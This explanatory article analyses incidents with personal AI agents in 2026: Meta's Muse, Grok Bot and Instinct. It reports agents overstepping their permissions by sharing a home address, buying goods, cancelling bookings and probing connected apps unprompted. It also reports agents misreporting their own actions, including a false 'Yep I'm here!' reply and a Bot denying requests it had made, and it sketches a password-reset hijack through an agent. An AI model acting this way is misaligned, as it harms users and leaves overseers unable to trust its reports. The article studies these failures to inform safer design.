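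Meta plans to release a confidential version before the end of the year. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including conversations with Muse, using a key that only the user holds. That would improve privacy, but it would not change what Muse sends to other people.

Meta employees have reported faults since the launch. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen of their internal posts for an article that The Straits Times ran as *Not a-Muse-d!*. One employee's Muse, which usually sent him weather and tide information for fishing, also sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances were someone else's. Other employees got messages about a childcare request they hadn't made or products they hadn't ordered. One got a reminder about a message on Signal, an app she didn't recall giving Muse access to.

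Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said that many of the suspected mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model made the information up. That is plausible, because a language model can easily invent a bank balance that is exact to the cent. If Meta is right, the separation between users held in those cases, though a false balance can still do harm if someone relies on it to pay a bill. But if even one of the balances was real, Muse showed one person's finances to another, which separate machines should prevent. Outsiders can't tell which happened without Meta's records.

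### A buyer at the door

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. One was for a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard. The Los Angeles Times reports that Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged for him to collect the keyboard that evening, all without Robb's knowledge.

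The buyer said he would come between 8 and 10 pm. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15, waited and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating.

Muse then apologized to the buyer in Robb's name before explaining to Robb what had happened, according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. In its message to Robb, quoted in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*, Muse admitted that the false reply had "made the no-show worse".

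The price the buyer had agreed to pay is unclear. Robb called the offer a lowball, and his screenshots show a listing at CA$15. Mint reports that Muse accepted $600, but also mentions an error in the displayed price. The $600 figure is probably wrong, since it is several times what this keyboard costs new.

Robb told Muse never to do this again and to check with him before agreeing to a pickup. Muse accepted the rule, but like the one Yue's agent saved, it works only if the model follows it. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which is more reliable.

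He and the buyer sorted out the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back to buy something else. Robb said it could have gone much worse if the stranger had turned up at a more vulnerable person's home. Even a rare mistake like this would affect many people if agents handled a lot of sales. Meta (2026) reported more than 3.5 million new Marketplace listings a day in the US and Canada. If Muse handled one percent of those, and one in a thousand of its sales ended this way, about 35 people a day would have an unexpected visitor.

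### What "Allow Always" allowed

Robb said at first that he had never approved the deal or the sharing of his address. The next day, Meta was still investigating, and Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

SMARTmania reports that Robb then went through the records with Meta's team and found the permission that explained it. During setup, Muse had requested permission to send automatic messages to Marketplace buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included his pickup address, which he had entered himself. But he had assumed that Muse would still need his approval before it accepted an offer or gave out the address.

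Meta said its review had found no breach of his privacy settings, and it promised to make the permission prompt clearer. A clearer prompt would help future sellers understand how much "Always" covers, but it wouldn't narrow the permission.

Meta's finding can be correct even though Robb never meant to let Muse share the address. Sentinel compares an action with the permission on record, which allowed Muse to message buyers. A message containing Robb's address was still a message to a buyer, so Sentinel had no basis for blocking it. The buyer got the address by asking for it, without hacking anything or hiding instructions in a message.

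Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes this as a gap between permitting a task and approving the actions within it. Some gap is unavoidable, because users who had to approve every action might as well do the task themselves. But they should be able to tell roughly which actions a permission includes.

In Meta's defense, Robb typed in the address, and a buyer needs the address to collect the keyboard. A person who asks an agent to sell something for pickup has arguably asked it to share the address with the buyer.

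I still think most of the responsibility is Meta's.

 

Its launch post says Muse checks with people before sensitive actions, which surely include telling a stranger where someone lives. Facebook advises Marketplace users not to share their home address and to meet in a public, well-lit place, according to Motor1's *Reached Right Into My Car*. Someone who had read that advice wouldn't expect an agent from the same company to send the address because of a button about messages.

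The choice between "once" and "always" also encourages people to grant too much permission. If ten buyers each sent five messages about a keyboard, choosing "once" each time would mean approving 50 replies for one small sale, so Robb would have good reason to choose "always" even if he had doubts.

The sale would have failed even if Robb had wanted Muse to agree to everything, because Muse didn't tell him a buyer was coming. A notification such as "Buyer coming tonight between 8 and 10" would have given him time to cancel or take the keyboard downstairs. Muse's audit trail also covers planned actions, but a user who has handed a sale to Muse may not think to check it.

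### Dividing "reply to buyers"

Muse already offers permissions narrower than "always". According to Axios, a user can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. None of these limits would have protected Robb. Even if he had restricted Muse to selling the keyboard on Marketplace to this buyer on that day, it could still have sent the same messages.

Dividing the permission by what a message does would be more useful, because replying to buyers includes at least four things with very different risks.

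| Permission | Example | What can go wrong | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss the item | "It's the compact model." | The buyer gets a wrong description | Always |
| Accept a price | "CA$15 works for me." | The seller loses money or has to back out | Always above a minimum, otherwise ask |
| Reveal an address | "Pickup is at 12 Elm Street." | A stranger knows where the seller lives | Ask for each buyer |
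| Confirm presence | "Yep, I'm here!" | The buyer waits for nobody | Only when the seller confirms it |

With these settings, Muse could have answered most of the 50 messages alone. It could also have asked about the price and the address together: "Sell the keyboard for CA$15 and give this buyer your address for pickup tonight between 8 and 10?" Robb would have had to answer only twice, once to agree to the sale and once when the buyer arrived.

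Marketplace already had something close to the first permission. *AI Solves Facebook Marketplace Sellers' Pet Peeve* (Steiner, 2026) describes a feature from March that uses information from the listing to draft and send replies when buyers ask whether an item is available. A standing permission makes sense here because the seller has already published the answer.

The other three are harder to enforce, because they all reach Sentinel as text for the same buyer. The address is probably the easiest to protect, since Meta could treat it like a password. The model would write a placeholder, and other software would insert the address after the seller approved. Buyers couldn't trick the model into revealing the address because it wouldn't have it. But Muse might find the address in a delivery email, so Sentinel should also search outgoing messages for it.

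To enforce a seller's minimum price, Meta could give the model a separate tool for accepting offers and have software reject any offer below that minimum. But the model could still write "CA$15 works for me" in an ordinary reply, and the buyer would reasonably treat that as a deal. A message can also fall somewhere between discussing a price and accepting one. For another of Robb's items, Muse seemingly suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum, an error Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press. Even if this wasn't a binding acceptance, a buyer who has read it has little reason to offer more.

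Sentinel could hold back any message that mentions an amount below the minimum. This would sometimes stop a harmless message about the cost of postage, and it would miss an offer of "half price". An occasional needless request matters much less than selling something for $100 too little.

Muse may not have the information it needs to confirm that the seller is home. "Yep, I'm here!" is a fine answer to someone who asks in a chat whether the seller is still around, but a person standing outside the building would take it to mean that the seller is inside. Muse could answer correctly by using the location of the seller's phone, but it would then be telling strangers when he is home and, by implication, when the home is empty. It would be safer to alert the seller and tell the buyer, "I've let him know you're outside."

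A seller who doesn't want to give out their address could choose a public meeting place in advance and let Muse share it without asking. Muse would still have to ask about the time, because the seller has to be there.

The buyer couldn't control any of these settings. He couldn't reliably tell Robb's messages from the software's, so he had little reason to doubt that someone was on the way down. Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". A label wouldn't have kept Robb's address private, but the buyer might have asked to hear from Robb himself before setting out.

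## Muse and Signal: permissions that reach other apps

Matt Robb's permission let Muse send more kinds of message than he realized. A permission can also give an agent access to more apps than the user realizes, as happened to the Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The Reuters investigation, published in November 2026, shows how Muse could have read that message.

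### What Reuters found

Many of the internal posts that Reuters reviewed came from a group where Meta's staff report faults to the team that builds Muse. Some of the faults cost money. The Straits Times, which carried the investigation, reports that one employee's Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another tester's Muse mistakenly signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month, up from $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*.

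Other posts described the suspected mix-ups between accounts. One employee's Muse offered to write to a seller about collecting a coffee table, which the employee called "not my conversation". Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances were real or invented. Meta told Ars Technica that some of the false reports contained made-up Bitcoin balances. It also said employees test versions of Muse the public doesn't have. The posts are therefore poor evidence of how often these faults affect ordinary users.

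The Signal reminder was easier to investigate. Reuters described it to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce it. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different systems.

| Device | Result | How Muse got the text |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages | Access to notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse read the messages | Accessibility and screenshot tools |
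| iPhone | Blocked | |

Signal encrypts a message on the sender's device and decrypts it on the recipient's. Muse read messages on the recipient's device, where they have to appear in readable form. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse did not break Signal's encryption.

The testers asked Muse for the messages, so their results show that it can read Signal but not how often it does so without being asked. Signal also competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so it has an interest in the outcome. But Meta's reply, that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, doesn't contradict anything the testers found.

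### Connectors and device permissions

A connector permission gives Muse access to a service the user connects, such as Gmail. A device permission covers a function of the phone or computer, such as its notifications or screen, and exposes whatever appears there, from any app.

On Android, a message could reach Muse like this:

1. The message arrives, and Signal decrypts it on the phone.
2. Signal gives Android a notification containing the sender's name and the text.
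3. Android displays the notification and makes it available to apps that have notification access.
4. Muse, which got that access during setup, reads the text.

These steps can happen whether or not the user has connected Signal to Muse. Meta's isolated virtual machines don't protect against them either, because the text comes from the user's own phone.

The Mac route is less direct. Apple's accessibility tools let one program operate others, for example so that people with disabilities can use a computer by voice. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) describes how an agent can use these tools and screenshots to capture a chat, extract the text from the image and reproduce it in the Muse app.

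A user who wants to keep Muse out of an app may therefore have to turn off two kinds of permission. For example, someone with Gmail on an Android phone may have given Muse both.

| | Gmail connector on | Gmail connector off |
|---|---|---|
| Notification access on | The whole mailbox, and other apps' notifications | Previews of new emails, and other apps' notifications |
| Notification access off | The whole mailbox | Nothing by either route |

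Muse still receives the sender, subject and first line of each new email through notifications after a user turns off the connector, even though doing so feels like disconnecting Gmail. If the user turns off only notification access, the connector can still fetch mail from Google's servers.

Meta tells users on its security page, "You set your permissions per connector", as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. A user who relied on that sentence would check the list of connectors and wrongly conclude that Muse couldn't read Signal.

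Meta and Google both say users must deliberately grant access to notifications. The employee didn't recall granting it, and a colleague replied that Muse had this access by default on Android. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If notification access is an ordinary step in setting up Muse, users can approve it without understanding that it includes their messages. They may think they are allowing Muse to send them notifications, which is a different permission.

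A better setup screen would say, "Muse will be able to read new messages from Signal, WhatsApp and your bank", using the names of apps on the user's phone. Meta could also narrow notification access without waiting for Google, by having Muse's software pass the model only notifications from apps the user has chosen and discard the rest. Until then, Signal users can set the app to hide the sender and text in its notifications, although they would have to open Signal to see who had written.

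### The dispute over a columnist's Mac

The agent's own account of which permission it used is unreliable. In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was discussing the new iPhone with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested writing an article on the subject. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that when he asked how it knew, Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications but not his chat history. Aten then found that it was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

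Aten said he had never given Muse Full Disk Access, the Mac permission that lets an app read protected files such as that database. Meta replied that Muse can read Messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and the Messages connector. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, David Singleton of Meta said that even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections, and that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

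In *Muse privacy and trust*, independent developer Reece (2026) tested part of this by adding code to his own Mac app that tried to read the Messages database, and macOS blocked the attempt. He then tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, a program that might already have access, and macOS displayed an approval request that Aten would have noticed.

This makes it more likely that someone had turned on Full Disk Access and perhaps forgotten. But Reece tested his own computer, and acknowledged that it is hard to reconstruct what happened on Aten's. The November tests also showed that Muse could read a different messaging app on a Mac by taking screenshots, which doesn't require access to that app's database.

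Aten, Meta and an outside developer could not settle the question because they had no trustworthy record of what Muse had read. The operating system is in a better position to keep one because it grants the access, and a language model can't fill gaps in the system's log with a plausible story.

### What Apple, Google and Signal changed

In macOS 27.2, one permission called Device Control and Data Access lets an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. An owner who wants an agent to fill in a form has to allow all of this access.

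On 16 November, Apple released a test version of macOS 27.3 that splits this permission in two. One is for accessibility software, and the other, called System & App Protection Override, is for programs that control other apps. The owner chooses which apps a program can control, so an agent can be given access to Mail but not Messages. Owners can also limit Full Disk Access to particular folders and require an app to ask each time it needs access. An indicator appears in the menu bar whenever one app uses the override to control another.

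The Straits Times reports that this "effectively closed" the route the testers had found on the Mac, but that is true only for new permissions. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) notes that existing permissions remain valid, so people who have already given Muse broad access must find the setting and change it themselves. Most Mac owners will also have to wait for the public release, which IBTimes Australia expects in December.

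Early testers have complained that they can't dismiss the indicator, even for harmless programs that arrange windows. Owners can disable the new warnings with typed commands, but then lose some of the new controls, according to *macOS 27.3*, an article on the German technology site ifun. People who see the warning all day for a harmless program may learn to ignore it when it appears for an agent.

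Google told Reuters that it was considering changes to give people more control over what they authorize, but didn't announce any.

On 20 November, Signal began blocking screenshots of its chats by default on iPhones with iOS 27. On Android it can't detect every screenshot attempt, so it turns the block on when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Users can turn the protection off, and iPhone users can also pause it for ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*.

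These blocks mainly concern the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence. They would not have stopped Muse in either of the successful tests. On the Android phone, Muse used notifications, which the screenshot block doesn't cover. On the laptop, it used screenshots, which Signal says it cannot reliably block on a Mac.

| Route to a Signal message | Response | What remains open |
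|---|---|---|
| Notifications on Android | Google is considering changes | The route still works if Muse has notification access |
| Accessibility tools and screenshots on a Mac | Apple has split the permission | Older permissions remain valid |
| Screen reading by a phone's built-in assistant | Signal blocks it by default | Some Android versions, and users who turn the block off |
| Files stored on the device | Apple lets Mac owners limit access to chosen folders | Signal's screenshot block has no effect on files |

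The iPhone result is also less reassuring for someone who uses Signal on both an iPhone and a Mac. The desktop app shows the same conversations, so Muse may be able to read them on the Mac even though it can't on the iPhone.

### Apps that exclude agents

In 2025 Signal blocked Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots, from capturing its window by marking the window with a flag intended for copyrighted films. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* (2025) reports that this could interfere with software used by people with impaired vision. Windows has no setting that lets Signal exclude Recall but not screen readers.

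Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, wants app developers to have "consistent technical ways" to mark their apps as off limits to AI agents. AI companies would honor the mark and operating systems would enforce it. ETV Bharat's *Signal Blocks Screenshots To Stop AI Agents Reading Private Chats* (2026) adds that Signal wants the mark to cover screen reading, notifications and files. This would prevent an agent that can't read a chat on the screen from reading it in a notification instead.

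The operating system needs to help enforce the mark, because a mark that only AI companies enforced would depend on each company's software, much as an instruction depends on the model to follow it. Microsoft set a precedent for what Whittaker wants when it excluded private browser windows from Recall by default.

However, the proposal could give app makers too much power. Meta could mark WhatsApp off limits to every agent, then build Muse's features into WhatsApp itself. A shop could exclude agents that compare its prices with a competitor's. Some banks and retailers already block agents, which may protect customers from an agent's mistakes but also stops them from delegating errands.

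If Signal forbids agents from reading and writing messages, people with disabilities could find it harder to communicate. Someone who can't use a touchscreen, for example, may want an agent to read their messages aloud and type the replies.

A mark that the owner can lift for one app and one agent would avoid most of these problems. Signal already lets users turn off its screenshot block, so the final decision is theirs. The mark would still make a difference for people who never look at their settings, because Muse would have to ask for access to Signal by name. The employee would probably have remembered agreeing to that.

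### Do companies have reason enough?

Two months before the Reuters investigation, Mark Zuckerberg responded to calls for a coordinated slowdown of AI development by arguing that competition and liability already give AI companies enough reason to act on safety. He used personal agents as evidence, writing that people won't want agents that "don't do what they ask", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, and that a company that neglects this will fall behind. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports that he also pointed to the "significant" liability companies would face for harm, and to Meta's decision to delay Muse while it strengthened security.

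The delay is evidence for his view, because no regulator seems to have ordered it and it set Meta back several months in a race with OpenAI. Pressure from customers and critics may also have helped on the Mac, where Apple tightened its permissions within two months of Aten's complaint.

But customers can only punish a company for a fault they notice. An agent can read a Signal notification without leaving any sign, and the employee found out only because Muse mentioned the message. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by November, and about a quarter of the people who had set up accounts returned each day. Many of them probably didn't know about the access, though some may have known and thought it worthwhile.

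Competition can also push companies to give agents too much access. An agent that reads every notification can offer more useful reminders, such as one to answer your sister, than an agent that reads only connected apps. A company that narrows its agent's access makes a safer product that will look less capable in a review.

Meta's terms of service weaken the liability argument because they hold users responsible for what Muse does. Courts may not always accept that. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, speaking to the Daily Caller News Foundation, compared an agent's maker to the owner of a dog that bites someone, who can't escape blame by saying the dog went rogue. Liability can also take a long time to reach a company. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits claiming that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Both services had been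 running for well over a decade by then, and Meta didn't admit wrongdoing.

Whittaker goes too far in the other direction when she accuses Meta of launching Muse "without showing any respect for basic privacy or cybersecurity". Meta keeps passwords away from the model and gives each user a separate machine, which are serious precautions. The evidence supports the narrower complaint that Meta let Muse use general permissions to read apps its users hadn't connected.

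Zuckerberg also assumes that an agent is safe if it does what its user asks. The testers asked Muse to read their Signal messages, and it did so on two of the three systems. An agent can follow its user's request and still give Meta a copy of messages that other people sent the user.

### The people who never agreed

The sister chose, or at least agreed, to use Signal, but she didn't install Muse, see its setup screens or accept Meta's terms. Aten's co-host was in the same position. Neither could protect a conversation by changing their own settings, because Signal's screenshot block works only on the device where it is switched on.

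This problem is older than AI, since a friend could always photograph a chat or read it aloud. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* makes this point and advises people to consider whether the recipient will respect their privacy. But a friend who forwards a message has chosen to share it, while an agent with notification access can receive every message whose text appears on the phone, and the friend may not know.

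Trusting your friends is also harder in a group. Suppose each member of a chat has a 5 percent chance of running an agent that can read it, and that their choices are independent. The chance that someone other than you has one is 5 percent in a two-person chat, but about 62 percent in a group of 20, where any of the other 19 might (1 − 0.95^19). Friends tend to use the same apps, so their choices aren't fully independent, but a large group is still much more exposed than a private chat.

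The sister also can't take a message back. If she sets it to disappear after a day, Signal will delete it from both phones, but it can't delete a copy that Muse has already sent to Meta's servers.

A Muse user could tell the people she messages that an agent reads her conversations, so they could decide what to write. That is reasonable for a few close friends, but people are unlikely to notify every plumber and school secretary who texts them. It is more practical to keep the agent out of private conversations by default, and for companies to use anything it does read only for the task the user gave it.

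Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many large technology companies in Europe, has begun to press for that second limit. In late October 2026, Elon Musk's X started training AI models on data gathered by Grok Bot. This included what the DPC calls third-party data, meaning personal information about someone that is shared between two other people. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* gives the example of holiday photos sent to a friend who uses the agent. Within weeks the DPC asked X to suspend this use of the data, and X confirmed that it had done so.

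The news reports of this all rely on one interview Dale Sunderland, a DPC commissioner, gave to Politico Europe. X didn't respond to Politico's request for comment. A named official describing his own agency's action is good evidence that it happened, but X only agreed to a request, and the DPC has not announced a finding that the training was illegal. The request is also separate from the inquiry the DPC opened in April 2025, which concerns training on public posts, as Associated Press' *Irish privacy watchdog investigates Elon Musk’s X’s use of personal data* (2025) reported at the time.

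The suspension doesn't prevent Grok Bot from reading the photos. Sunderland said that running AI agents is not itself the problem, and that regulators must examine what companies later do with the data. Gerke explains in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that giving an agent material for a task doesn't automatically allow the company to train a model on the personal data in it. The friend can ask Grok Bot to sort the holiday photos into an album, but that doesn't mean the people in them have agreed to let their data train a later model.

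The DPC is also talking to a second company, which Sunderland didn't name, about similar plans. According to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных*, that company has not yet started using the data. Objecting is more effective before training starts, because removing someone's photos from a trained model is much harder than leaving them out.

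## Grok Bot and Instinct: wrong recipients and unapproved actions

The Irish suspension may keep a friend's holiday photos out of a future model, but Grok Bot can also send its user's information to the wrong people. In the autumn of 2026, one Grok Bot posted its owner's bank balances to his company's Slack. Instinct, a rival agent that people text through Apple's Messages or WhatsApp, bought a swimsuit that its user says she never approved. The bank connection was read-only, and Instinct normally asked before it paid by card. Those protections may have worked as designed, but they didn't cover either incident.

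### Bank balances in the company Slack

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, used two Grok Bots. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts but not move money, and "Chief of Staff" was linked to his work Slack. Mint, which carried the Wall Street Journal's story, reports that an employee sent him a "heads up" about a Slack message that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance.

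Mac thought he had kept personal and work matters separate. According to him, the agent confused chat groups with similar names, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. It is still unclear how Personal CFO came to post in the work Slack at all. xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), published under SpaceXAI's older name, says a user's Bots can message each other and share context, which may be how this happened. The company promises to isolate users from each other, but that doesn't separate two Bots with the same owner. It also says each Bot has its own cloud computer, whereas Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) summarizes the product's documentation as describing a shared one.

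Read-only access protected Mac's money but not his privacy, because an agent can disclose anything it can read if it has any way to send text out. Once the balances were in a model's working text, any tool that sends text could pass them on.

The number of possible leaks also grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent that can read six services and send through four has 24 combinations of source and destination (6 × 4). If its owner connects one more app that the agent can both read and post to, the total rises by 11 to 35 (7 × 5).

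A rule limiting where the agent can post would have protected Mac better. The harness tracks which tools have supplied text during a session, so it could block posts to any shared channel after the agent has read bank data. This would sometimes block a harmless message to colleagues, which seems acceptable. A milder version would hold the post and show the prompt "Post to house-team (14 members)?" The member count would help the user spot the wrong channel when names are similar. Muse made a related mistake while organizing a 13th birthday party, when it treated two invited children with the same first name as one. The mother noticed only because she checked the guest list.

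### A swimsuit bought with store credit

Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco, returned a swimsuit and asked Instinct to show her alternatives from the same site. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order.

Benning's explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and this order used store credit. If she is right, Instinct based its approval step on the payment method, but she cared whether the shop received an order. Many other actions can cost money without an immediate card payment.

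| Action | Is there a card payment at the time? | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering with store credit | No | The credit, if the shop refuses a return |
| Booking a restaurant | Often not | A no-show fee |
| Canceling a flight | No | Some or all of the fare |
| Starting a free trial | Often not | A subscription fee later |

Instinct has reportedly made the second and third of these mistakes too. It booked Benning a dinner in New York despite having information that she had other plans that night, and the restaurant agreed to waive its $50-a-head no-show fee. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays claims two other users made on X. One said they had asked about a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct canceled the flight before showing what that would cost. The other said he paid $200 after Instinct made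 a restaurant booking he hadn't authorized.

A check on card details can fail to stop an agent from trying to pay without approval. NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* describes how Amanda Williamson of Deloitte asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova, expecting it to ask before buying. It tried to complete the order with a card saved in her supermarket account, which didn't require a security code, and failed only because the card had expired.

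It would be safer to require approval based on an action's effect, such as placing an order, making a booking or canceling one. This is simple if the agent uses a `place_order` tool. A browser agent just clicks on things, so the harness has to identify which button places the order. As a precaution, it could hold every click on a checkout page for approval.

The agent can still do most of the work. In the Hindustan Times article *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, a columnist had a dot find the cancellation pages for several subscriptions, then clicked the unsubscribe buttons themselves. The dot then finished the job. This worked well, but it depended on the dot following an instruction to wait.

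### A mailbox opens other accounts

Another Instinct user reported that the agent had taken a login code from Gmail to cancel event bookings, then gave a false account of how it had done so. An agent can do this even if the user never connected it to the ticket site:

1. It opens the site in its browser and enters the user's email address.
2. The site emails a one-time login code.
3. The agent reads the code in the mailbox and types it into the site.
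4. The site accepts the agent as the user and lets it cancel the bookings.

The code is supposed to prove that whoever is logging in controls the mailbox, and the agent does control it. This shortcut is attractive in Instinct because, according to Hindustan Times, users can't take over its browser to type in a login themselves. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* points out that an agent that can fetch such a code can also read everything else in the inbox.

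In *Agentic Email*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) calls email "the nerve center of my life" and says that giving a gullible agent direct access to it is scary. Many password resets go through email, which adds to his worry. An attacker could tell the agent that its owner had forgotten a password, have it forward the reset email, and take over the account. Fowler's main objection is that an agent able to read and send email has all three parts of what Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside world.

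Read-only access to Gmail would have protected Summer Yue's inbox from deletion, but it wouldn't prevent this kind of login, because the agent only needs to read the code and the damage happens on another site. Fowler describes a stricter setup, where the agent has read-only access to mail and no internet connection. It writes its suggested replies in a plain text file for a person to review, because plain text can't hide instructions the way a formatted email can. He admits that such an agent is far less capable. It couldn't book a table, for example.

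People who give their agent a browser can still keep it out of some accounts. They can move their bank's account recovery to a second email address that the agent can't read, or log in with an authenticator app instead of emailed codes. A mail connector could also withhold login codes and reset links from the model, although it would miss some and occasionally hide a useful email.

Disconnecting the mailbox may not remove what the agent has already read. One tester quoted in The Geek's *Персональный ИИ-агент Instinct вызвал вопросы к приватности пользователей* said that Instinct kept summarizing emails after he disconnected his Google account, and the agent said it had stored their contents for later searches. Unlike login codes, which expire within minutes, stored bank statements remain sensitive.

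### Requests that the chat history didn't show

Instinct's false account of the event bookings is less surprising given what happened at NewCore, which sells security software for agents. NewCore gave employees Grok Bots and routed the Bots' tool calls through its own gateway, which held each call and notified the owner. If the owner didn't approve the call within three minutes, it expired.

NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) reports that two Bots made 31 requests over five days that neither owner had asked for. The gateway stopped all of them. Researchers set up the second Bot to check the finding after seeing the first Bot's requests. BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* gives the times for the second Bot.

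| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| First evening, 6:46 and 7:54 pm | The Bot tried to read a calendar after its owner had closed his laptop |
| Fourth day, until 4:14 pm | It did work he had approved, and he declined four offers of recurring tasks |
| Next morning, 7:46 to 8:03 am | It tried Google Calendar, Gmail, GitHub and Notion |
| From 11:13 am | It tried those four again, and Slack |
| 5:38 pm | It told him it had been idle overnight and hadn't touched any of them |

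SpaceXAI's support team said this was a built-in feature. The company's servers periodically wake a Bot to look for useful work, even when the owner's computer is off. NewCore's researcher told Ars Technica that the documentation didn't explain that these checks could reach connected apps, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*.

SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* reports that the owner turned down a morning summary, an evening count of code changes, repeats of other analyses and the automatic acceptance of meeting invitations. Some headlines slightly overstated this by saying he had told the Bot four times to stop. The Bot answered, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. It may have kept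 that promise literally, but anyone who read it would reasonably expect the Bot to stay out of their mailbox until they wrote again.

The Bot's permissions specified which apps it could use but not what could trigger it. At first, owners could not turn off its background checks. SpaceXAI added a switch on 12 November, eight days after NewCore complained, but left the checks on by default. A harness could instead let the agent read mail during a task its owner has started but block it from doing so during a background check.

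NewCore has a commercial interest in this story, and its count of 31 requests needs some care because a Bot that keeps getting no answer may try more apps than one whose first request succeeds. Still, the support team's explanation and the new switch confirm the main finding. Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* reports that all 31 requests were attempts to read data, although the connected apps also allowed the Bots to send emails and change calendar events.

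The Bot looked through its history before answering and didn't find the background checks there, which probably explains its denial. SocialMag notes that the answer was wrong whether or not anything like deception was involved. A model can only answer questions about its past actions from the text it receives, so its answers are unreliable even without deception.

A reliable log has to come from the software that makes the calls. An invented entry might look like this:

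```
07:46  started by: background check
       call:       read_calendar (today)
       approval:   requested, no answer
       result:     not run
```

The owner would have found the answer at once in the "started by" line. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the log has to cover every route the agent can use. NewCore's gateway records only the calls that pass through it. SpaceXAI says a Bot can use websites as its owner does, so a Bot logged in to Gmail in its own browser could probably read mail without the gateway recording it. The company that runs the harness can keep a more complete record, and its customers should be able to see it.

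### Why the reports don't give an error rate

Benning says that Instinct works perfectly 90 percent of the time, but that is one person's impression after about a month. The number of published complaints isn't a reliable measure of the error rate either, because even a low rate could produce many of them. Instinct's founder has said that purchases made through it are approaching a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. If the average purchase were $100, that would be about 27,000 purchases a day. An error in one purchase in 10,000 would then produce about three bad purchases a day, and an error in one in 100 would produce about 270.

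The people in these stories are also unusual because they include a chief executive and a communications professional, who know how to get a complaint heard. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told the Daily Caller News Foundation that there are probably many other incidents for each one disclosed. That seems likely, but nobody can calculate a rate from it.

NewCore's finding generalizes better than the others, even though it comes from two accounts and a few later checks, because the company described a feature that was on for every customer. Mac's leak depended on a mistake that may be common or very rare.

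METR has a larger collection, which by May 2026 contained 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intent, including cases of overreach and attempts to avoid detection, according to Mint. The collection is useful for learning how agents fail. But if it doubled, that could mean that agents had become worse, that more people were using them, or that more people were looking for incidents.

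Developers can measure how often a model exceeds its instructions, because they know how many tasks they gave it. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The report is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to hurried startups, but it doesn't show how often Instinct or Grok Bot makes such mistakes.

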